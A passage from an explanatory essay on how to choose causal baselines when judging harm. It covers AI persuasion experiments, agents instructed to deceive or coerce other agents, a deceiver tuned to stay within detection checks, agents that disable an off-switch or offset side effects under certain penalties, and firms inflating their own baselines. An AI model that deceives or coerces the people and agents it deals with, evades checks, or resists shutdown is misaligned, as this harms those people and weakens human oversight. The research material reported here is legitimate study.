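| Randomly recruited members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, with the AI held to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

Comparison with the neutral chat measures the conversation's effect on someone who would otherwise have heard no argument. The debaters are a better baseline for a campaign that would otherwise have hired people. The last row shows one cause of the AI's advantage, which disappeared when the AI could no longer send long messages almost instantly.

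The timing of the measurement also matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect compared with the neutral chat had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They also note that the public benefit of AI persuasion depends on what it replaces, because much existing political advocacy is itself selective or misleading.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) uses campaign advertisements as the baseline. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, recent language models were more persuasive than standard advertisements, although earlier research had found no such advantage. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

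All these experiments put people into a conversation designed to influence them, whereas in ordinary life they can talk about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

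The secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (about 21 points). Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. This is fair for the average user, but it doesn't show that secret persuasion is weak when it happens. If the policy came up with only one user in ten, and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, it moved that one user by 0.34 standard deviations, nearly as much as the open conversation did. The experiment also measures only what the secret instruction added to the effect of an ordinary chatbot, which may shift people's views too.

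### Running an AI agent again

Testing both versions of the chatbot on the same customer would not reveal her counterfactual choice, because she would remember the first version when she saw the second. Researchers can avoid this problem with an AI agent by restarting it from a saved point, so that it has no memory of the first run. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues did this, generally running each scenario 100 times per pair of models with an instruction to influence the other agent and 100 times without it.

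An agent may ignore an instruction to influence its target, so giving the instruction is not the same as exerting the influence. Suppose an agent threatens its target in 60% of runs when researchers tell it to, and never otherwise. The table gives the share of runs in which the target agrees.

| | Runs in which the agent would threaten if told to (60%) | Other runs (40%) | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
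| Without the instruction | 14% | 4% | 10% |
| With the instruction | 34% | 4% | 22% |

Smith, Guo and colleagues estimate three quantities:

- **The effect of the prompt** compares all runs with the instruction to all runs without it. Here it is 22 − 10 = 12 points.
- **The effect conditional on an attempt** keeps only the instructed runs in which the agent actually made the attempt and broke no other rules. Here it is 34 − 10 = 24 points.
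- **The complier average causal effect** is the effect of attempting among runs in which the agent attempts only when told to. Here it is 34 − 14 = 20 points.

The second figure is too high because this agent makes threats mainly in runs where the target was more willing to agree anyway. We can't observe the 14% directly, because we can't see whether an agent without the instruction would have obeyed it. But we can get the right answer by dividing the effect of the instruction by the increase in attempts, 12/0.6 = 20. This works only if the instruction never discourages an attempt and affects the target only through attempts.

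The effect of the prompt is the right quantity for deciding whether to allow such instructions, but to judge what a threat did to its target, we need the effect among compliers.

The second assumption failed in the tests where the target was a reviewer who could approve or reject a request. Uninstructed runs ended at the reviewer's first decision, but instructed runs continued after a rejection, with up to four replies from the reviewer. If a reviewer had an independent 10% chance of approving each time, allowing four decisions instead of one would raise the approval rate to 34%, an increase of 24 percentage points without any influence. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates include the effect of these extra chances. Persuasion, deception and coercion all raised approvals on average, but part of the rise probably comes from the extra chances. A fairer baseline would let an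 uninstructed agent resubmit its request as many times as an instructed one.

### Negotiating a meeting

Another of their tests avoids that problem. Two AI assistants negotiate a one-hour meeting for two team leads, each seeing only its own side's calendar. Each lead's preferred slot clashes with something on the other's calendar, and exactly one slot is acceptable to both. The first assistant scores 1 for its lead's preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly slot or no meeting.

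| First assistant's instruction | Preferred slot | Acceptable slot | Costly slot or no meeting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0.5% | 0.511 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 35.0% | 0.506 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.782 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.544 |

On average, persuasion had almost no effect on the first assistant's score. But the baseline is so regular that we know roughly what would have happened without persuasion in nearly every run. In at least a third of the runs, persuasion got the first assistant a better slot than the usual compromise, and in at least another third it led to a worse outcome. In every run that ended without a meeting, the first assistant had held out for its preferred slot to the end.

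The score also measures only the influencer's outcome, so the average effect can be nearly zero even when the target loses a lot. The first lead's preferred slot is bad for the target, the second lead, who also gets nothing if the negotiation fails. Under persuasion, the second lead ended up with a bad slot or no meeting in about 71% of runs, compared with about 3% at baseline.

The results depended heavily on which model was the target. When the first assistant tried persuasion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up the preferred slot in only 1% of runs, and 62% of its runs ended without a meeting. GPT-5.4 mini gave up the slot in 62% of runs.

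The coercion figures are not comparable with the others. An assistant using coercion could not concede, and a mistake in the set-up limited its negotiations to 8 messages instead of 12. About half of the runs reached that limit, and some of them might have ended in a deal with more time. Smith and colleagues therefore treat the measured effect as a minimum.

### Replaying the same random numbers

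Rerunning an agent gives probabilities for one situation, which is better than an average over many. If the target always agrees after a threat and never agrees without one, we know the threat caused it to agree. When the answer varies between runs, we can learn more by controlling the randomness. Richens and colleagues point out that counterfactuals can be measured directly in a simulation, because the hidden random noise is known.

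A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, then using a random number to pick one. Researchers can save these random numbers, change the message the model received, and replay the conversation with the same numbers. This carries out Pearl's three steps on a real program.

The result can depend on a detail that seems irrelevant. Suppose a target replies with one word.

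| | Yes | Later | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a neutral message | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| After a threat | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and moves down its list of words until their probabilities add up to more than that number. If the list runs "yes, later, no", a number below 0.3 gives "yes" after either message, and a number between 0.3 and 0.4 gives "yes" only after the threat, so the threat causes 10% of targets to agree. If the list runs "later, yes, no", numbers from 0.5 to 0.8 give "yes" after the neutral message and numbers from 0.1 to 0.5 give "yes" after the threat. These ranges don't overlap, so the threat causes 40% to agree.

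Those are the two ends of the range for the lender's trial. For a program that uses one of these lists, the replay gives the correct counterfactual. But it would be odd to hold someone responsible for four times as many wrongs because of the order of a list. For most purposes, it seems better to report the probabilities with and without the threat and to use replays to see how a conversation might have gone.

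Replays also become harder to interpret as a conversation gets longer, because once one word changes, the model applies the later random numbers to a different text. Someone who uses a model through a company's website usually can't control its random numbers.

### A test that the target can run

The methods so far need an experimenter who can create the alternative. A target in a negotiation has only its own experience and expectations. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework designed to let such a target notice that something is wrong even if it can't understand the deception. The framework is called ℵ-IPOMDP, after the IPOMDP, a standard model of agents that form beliefs about one another.

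Their main example is a game of 12 rounds. In each round a sender offers to share one unit of money, and both players get nothing if the receiver rejects the offer. The receiver can imagine only simple senders, which either make random offers or bargain up to a fixed limit. Rejecting a low offer may persuade a bargainer to offer more but has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver accepts anything from a sender it believes to be random.

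A more sophisticated sender can exploit this by making one generous offer, which convinces the receiver that the sender is random, and then a run of low ones, which the receiver keeps accepting. To measure its loss properly, the receiver would have to know what it would have earned if it had seen through the trick. It can't work that out, so it compares its actual earnings with what it expected to earn.

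The receiver simulates many games against each kind of sender it can imagine and makes two checks:

1. Do the offers form a typical pattern? The receiver compresses the sequence with an ordinary file-compression program. A sequence that is much more repetitive than the simulated ones compresses too well.
2. Do its total earnings fall within the range from the simulations?

If no kind of sender passes both checks, the receiver concludes that it faces something outside its experience and refuses to cooperate from then on. Refusing costs the receiver money too, but the prospect of refusal deters a sender who knows the rule.

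In simulations, the checks reduced the gap between the players' earnings. Alon and colleagues let the deceiver know exactly how the checks worked, and it varied its offers and paid enough to stay within the limits. The method therefore limits how much a deceiver can take but doesn't prevent deception. Stricter limits left less room for deception, but they also made the receiver reject senders who really were random, which lowered the receiver's earnings.

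The baseline here is the behaviour of opponents that the target can imagine. An honest opponent can fail the checks if its strategy is unfamiliar, and a deceiver can pass them by taking only a little. A failed check gives the target good reason to protect itself or ask for an investigation, but it is weak evidence of deception.

### When the baseline doesn't carry over

An AI agent may behave differently if it realises it is being tested. Smith and colleagues did not control for this awareness, which they note could make models either more careful or less restrained. If a model is equally suspicious with and without the influence, some of the distortion may cancel out when the two cases are compared. But a message full of threats may look more like a test than a routine request does, and the comparison would then measure the target's suspicion as well as its response to the threats.

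Results on one task may also be a poor predictor of results on another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding ranked six models by how often they manipulated others in five tasks, including bargaining, debate and sales. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Four of the ten pairs of tasks had negative correlations, and the model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. With only six models, any single correlation could easily arise by chance, but the average gives little support for a general tendency to manipulate.

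Their bargaining task also shows that the instructions in the control condition matter. GPT-5.5 lied in 59% of cases when its instructions permitted manipulation, in 41% when they barely mentioned it, and never when they forbade it. Permission therefore raised the rate of lying by 18 percentage points compared with minimal instructions, and by 59 points compared with a ban. Both baselines are reasonable, but only the minimal instructions show what happens when a developer forgets to mention manipulation.

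Finally, a baseline measured on one model may not hold for another. In another test by Smith and colleagues, two AI researchers worked side by side, and one moved towards the other's direction without any deliberate influence in 0 to 16% of runs, depending on the pair of models. Each pair had only about 50 runs, so some of the variation is chance. For several models in the other tests, the provider gave a general name but no dated version, so a researcher who repeats the experiment under the same name could be testing a different model.

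For future cases, auditors can measure the baseline again whenever a model changes. For a past case, they need the version that was running, its instructions and the messages it received. If the company has deleted that version, auditors can only estimate its behaviour from similar models.

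## How agents and firms can shift the baseline

Measuring a baseline gets harder when the agents being judged know how the measurement works, because they can then get a better verdict without behaving better. They can change what would have happened without their act, mislead whoever estimates it, or argue for whichever reasonable baseline favors them most. A car dealer, for example, could buy all the other car lots in town, forge old sales records, or insist that a court compare his lies with saying nothing instead of with telling the truth.

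### Changing what would really have happened

AI researchers have studied this problem in work on side effects, such as an agent breaking a vase on its way to a goal. Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, so some of them subtract a general penalty from its reward:

total reward = task reward − β × distance from the baseline state

The baseline state is how the world would have been in some alternative course of events, and β sets the size of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

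- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

They tested these in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds where an agent moves between squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the test lasts 20 steps.

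Suppose the vase would break at step 3, and the agent takes it off at step 1. The agent can then leave the vase somewhere safe, or put it back at step 2 so that it breaks at step 4. For the starting-state and inaction baselines, let the penalty be 1 for each step at which the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. For stepwise inaction, let the penalty be 10 for each action that changes whether the vase will break.

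| Baseline | Total if the agent leaves the vase safe | Total if it puts the vase back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 | 33 |
| Inaction | 32 | 49 |
| Stepwise inaction | 40 | 30 |

With the inaction baseline, the agent does best by collecting its reward and then letting the vase break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. They tested this baseline with eight distance measures, and their agents offset under five of them.

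The starting state is a good baseline for the vase but a bad one when other people are changing the world too. In another gridworld, the belt carries sushi to a customer. If the customer eats it, the world departs from the starting state, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt before the customer can reach it, a behavior called interference.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced stepwise inaction, which avoids both failures but makes the agent's earlier actions part of the baseline. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, doing nothing would no longer save the vase by the time it lands. Designers therefore usually simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing after each action, so that the agent is penalized for the broken vase at the moment of the drop.

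Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) show in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that this repair still misses some delayed effects. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose the agent loses 10 points if the vase breaks and 1 point for the time it takes to close the door. With stepwise inaction, the 10-point penalty applies as soon as the agent opens the door, because the vase would break if it then did nothing. After that, the baseline already includes a broken vase, so the agent loses nothing more by leaving the door open and 1 point by closing it. It therefore leaves the door open. With the inaction baseline, the agent loses 10 points if it leaves the door open and 1 if it closes it, so it closes the door.

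A gang benefits from the same kind of moving baseline when it breaks a shop's windows and then compares the shop's earnings with last week's. An agent in training also benefits when each policy that passes a deception check becomes the reference for the next check.

An off-switch shows how much the details of "doing nothing" matter. Turner and colleagues measure distance by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a list of other goals:

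penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the most the agent could still earn on goal i. Suppose one such goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 per step, and each step counts for 0.4% less than the one before. The agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it disables the switch now, it can earn 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step and earn 249. The penalty is therefore 1, although an agent that really did nothing would lose the whole 250. A liar could argue in the same way that his lie made almost no difference, because he would otherwise have told it a minute later.

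In Turner and colleagues' experiments, agents with this simple penalty disabled the switch. Agents that compared several steps of continued inaction left it alone.

### Repairing the inaction baseline

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper rewards an agent for staying able to carry out possible future tasks. To discourage interference, it also imagines a reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. If the real agent could finish a future task in n steps and the reference agent in m, the reward for that task is

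γ^max(n, m)

where γ is a number slightly below 1. The slower of the two agents sets the reward, so the real agent gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been by default. Once the customer has eaten the sushi in the default world, keeping the sushi is worth nothing. In the experiments, agents without the reference agent interfered with the sushi in every test, and agents with it never did. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the averages were 0.64 and 0.05 interferences per test.

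Running the default policy from the start solves the door problem but again gives the agent a reason to let the rescued vase break. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss one remedy, continuing to reward the agent for as long as the task stays done. They object that many tasks have no clear end, that a large enough reward could make other damage worthwhile, and that the agent would gain a reason to resist being switched off.

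They argue that undoing an effect is good when the effect was only a means to the task, like the open door, and bad when it was the purpose of the task, like the intact vase. This seems right, but applying it requires knowing why people wanted the task done, and a comparison between two states of the world doesn't contain that information.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a self-driving car's baseline is to stop steering on a winding road, the baseline is a crash, so the car receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Multiplying the penalty would not help, because it is zero. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that following the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define for every task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human, in which the baseline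 is how well an agent would do if it always did so. This suits the car better, if the comparison starts before the car has steered into danger.

Recent work has mostly kept the older baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calibrates the strength of Turner and colleagues' penalty.

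### A cartel that overstates its costs

A firm can also leave the true alternative as it is and change what other people believe about it. Take again the two firms that have no costs and face a price of 12 − Q. They would charge 4 if they competed and 6 as a cartel. If each unit cost c to make, each firm would produce (12 − c)/3 units in the Nash equilibrium, and the price would be

(12 + 2c)/3

At a unit cost of 3, the competitive price is 6. So if the firms form a full cartel, charge 6 and persuade an auditor that each unit costs them 3, their price looks exactly competitive.

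| Unit cost the auditor believes | Competitive price | Profit-gain index at a price of 6 | Overcharge on 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true) | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.82 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

An audit based on regret would clear them too.

The obvious defence is to check costs against invoices, engineering estimates and the costs of similar firms. An auditor can also watch how prices respond to a change in demand. If demand changed so that the price became 15 − Q, honest competitors with a cost of 3 would charge 7, while a cartel with no costs would maximise its profit by charging 7.50. But a cartel that expected this test could charge 7 and its profit would fall only from 56.25 to 56, so the test works best when the firms don't know about it.

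An auditor who assumed the lowest plausible cost would catch the cartel but would also accuse honest firms. Two competitors whose units really cost 3 would also charge 6, and an auditor who assumed a cost of zero would mistake them for a perfect cartel.

### Five days at a paper mill

Some firms have inflated their baselines in demand response programmes, in which power grid operators pay customers to use less electricity when supply is short. Operators can measure what a customer uses, but they have to estimate what it would otherwise have used, often from its past consumption.

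A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, exploited such an estimate in 2007. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates American wholesale power markets, describes the case in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). The mill needed about 95 megawatts and usually made nearly all of it with its own generator. It cut the generator's output by 30 to 40 megawatts during the five days in July when the grid operator set the mill's baseline, and bought replacement power from the grid at an extra cost of $120,000.

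After that, the mill returned to normal operations, which looked like a large cut in consumption compared with the inflated baseline. It offered this "reduction" every working day, almost always at the lowest permitted price, so the operator nearly always accepted. The baseline stayed the same as long as the operator kept accepting, so the mill's ordinary consumption never corrected it.

Over about six months, electricity customers in New England paid $3.34 million for reductions that never happened. The mill received $2.84 million, more than 20 times what it had spent on inflating the baseline, and the rest went to its consultant and a middleman. In the settlement, the mill admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to return the money and pay a $10 million penalty. Because the mill was bankrupt, FERC accepted $3.04 million to cover both, $200,000 more than the mill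 had received. FERC also fined a second company, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, $5 million for claiming false reductions in the same programme, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013).

Firms can also claim credit for savings that would have happened without them. In April 2026, FERC (2026) found that American Efficient had used sales records to claim energy savings it had no part in producing. The company sold more than 20 gigawatts of these claims in a single regional market. E&E News' *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine* reports that the company must pay a $722 million penalty and give up $410 million in profits. American Efficient denies wrongdoing. Mondaq's *What Regulators Can't See* notes that two grid operators had already decided to stop counting energy efficiency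 in the markets concerned. This prevents false claims but also ends payments to firms whose savings were real.

### Making waste in order to destroy it

The Rumford mill had to distort its behaviour for only five days. Under some carbon credit schemes, firms gained by doing so for years.

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, they could earn credits for destroying it. The baseline was the amount of gas they would have released without the scheme. But if a factory makes extra HFC-23 because of the credits, destroying that extra gas doesn't reduce emissions, and whoever buys the credits can emit more.

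The rewards were large because each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, and these gases trap far more heat per tonne. One tonne of sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), another gas in the scheme, counted as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In mid-2011, credits sold for more than €10, so destroying one tonne of SF₆ earned more than €239,000.

*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes three projects at two Russian plants that produced both gases. Two of the projects initially followed rules that limited the reward for making extra waste. In June 2011 they dropped these safeguards and applied the change retroactively from January 2010. Starting in the second quarter of 2011, waste generation rose abruptly to levels unprecedented at those plants. The third project never had the safeguards, and its waste also rose once it could earn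 credits.

Most of the increase came from producing more waste per tonne of product. At one plant, waste SF₆ rose from 2% of useful SF₆ before the credits to 16.9% between 2008 and 2010, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Kollmuss and colleagues report an estimate of 28 to 33 million excess credits across the two sites, or 66–79% of all credits issued for the periods without safeguards.

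Nobody can observe how these plants would have run without credits, but the timing is strong evidence that the credits caused the increases. They came exactly when waste became more profitable, at every plant and for both gases. Outside auditors did little to stop the increases. The original project documents said that the plants had already destroyed some HFC-23 before the scheme, the revised documents said that they had destroyed none, and a different auditing firm confirmed each version.

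The Clean Development Mechanism, a larger Kyoto scheme for developing countries, had a similar problem. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* reports that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The scheme capped the ratio of waste to product for which a plant could earn credits. Carbon Market Watch's *AM0001 Revision request* (2010) found that most plants ran just above their cap, which suggests they were using it as a target.

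The total effect of that scheme is less certain. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* describes a later study in which some projects received too many credits and others too few, so the errors may have cancelled out. That would matter for the climate, but it wouldn't make any one plant's baseline accurate.

### Making exaggeration expensive

Asking firms for their own baselines can work if exaggeration costs them enough. Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues (2017) design such a scheme for electricity customers in *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs*. In its simplest version, each customer reports how much power it plans to use. The programme then picks customers at random and pays them for using less than they reported. Customers it doesn't pick pay a penalty if they use less than they reported.

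Suppose electricity costs 20 cents per unit, the reward is 60 cents per unit saved, the penalty is at least 20 cents, and each customer has a 10% chance of being picked. A customer who adds one unit to its report expects to gain 0.1 × 60 = 6 cents. If it isn't picked, it must either pay the penalty or buy a unit it doesn't want, for an expected cost of at least 0.9 × 20 = 18 cents. Exaggerating therefore loses money. In general, it doesn't pay as long as the chance of being picked is at most

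price of electricity / (reward + price of electricity)

which is 25% here. Muthirayan and colleagues prove that reporting the truth is then each customer's best choice. They also develop a fuller version, in which customers report how much they value electricity as well.

The scheme works because on most days the operator doesn't ask a customer to reduce its use, and can check whether the customer uses what it reported. The Rumford mill escaped this check by offering a reduction every working day. A regulator could run a similar check on a company with a persuasive chatbot by randomly switching off the persuasion for some users. Switching off a cartel at random would be harder, since its members could keep charging the agreed price.

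*Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (2020) warns that the extra work of self-reporting may discourage customers from taking part.

### Arguing for a convenient baseline

Even when everybody agrees on the facts, whoever builds the causal model has to decide whether a self-driving car could have alerted its driver, whether a second robber stays idle when we remove the first, and whether a patient's default is full health or her present condition. Each choice can be reasonable on its own, and someone who knows which verdict each would produce can choose the ones that lead to the verdict they want.

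Having more baselines to choose from makes this worse. Suppose a company's chatbot harms customers, and the company could compare it with an honest chatbot, a human salesperson, a rival's chatbot, last year's version or no chatbot at all. If each comparison has an independent 20% chance of missing the harm, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The comparisons would probably share data, which would lower this figure, but a company that publishes only its best result still has a much higher than 20% chance of looking harmless.

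Honest researchers face a milder version of the problem. In 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. This is a fair way to test whether a baseline can work at all, but a designer who could write down those preferences would hardly need a side-effect penalty.

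Choosing at random can remove some of this freedom. Turner and colleagues' penalty requires a list of other goals, which a designer could pick to get the result they want. The researchers drew the goals at random instead, and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

Researchers can also publish how the verdict changes with each choice. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) recommends this for simulations of online communities, where a platform might want to know whether a moderation policy would prevent abuse. Researchers would run the same discussion many times with and without the policy, then report how the conclusions vary with the policy, the discussion and the threshold for counting something as abuse.

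### Defences that work against each other

Fixing the baseline in advance stops people from choosing it after seeing the results. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, lets designers specify the reference action beforehand. But announcing the baseline also gives people time to inflate it. The Rumford mill, for instance, knew which days would count. Carbon Pulse describes a study in which some refrigerant factories had raised production during 2001–2004, the years that set their baselines. It is safer to announce the baseline rule but use data from before anyone expected the rule, or to pick the days at random afterwards.

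Outsiders can set a baseline that no single firm controls. For HFC-23, the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* considered a fixed waste rate of 1%. Since plants typically produce 1.5–4%, a plant with a rate of 3% would earn credits for only a third of its gas and would gain nothing by making more waste per tonne of product. It could still gain by making more product, so a fixed rate needs a limit on output too. This protection makes the baseline less accurate, because most plants would have produced more than 1%.

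Another defence is to use several baselines at once. The used-car seller's lie harmed the buyer compared with honesty but not compared with silence. If harm under any baseline is enough to condemn the seller, he can't escape by arguing that silence is the right baseline, but almost any sale will look harmful compared with one that is better for the buyer. If condemning him requires harm under every baseline, he can escape by adding one under which the lie did no harm. As long as the seller doesn't choose the baselines, the "any" rule seems reasonable for deciding whom to investigate, and the "every" rule for deciding whom to punish.

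Finally, an investigator can look for conduct that is wrong whatever would have happened otherwise, such as forged records or a secret agreement on prices. FERC's case against the Rumford mill relied partly on such conduct. Its investigators concluded that the mill had knowingly misrepresented its normal consumption and had offered reductions it never intended to make. They could establish this from the mill's plans and actions without estimating its consumption on any particular day. But to calculate how much money the mill should return, they still had to compare its claims with what it would have used anyway.
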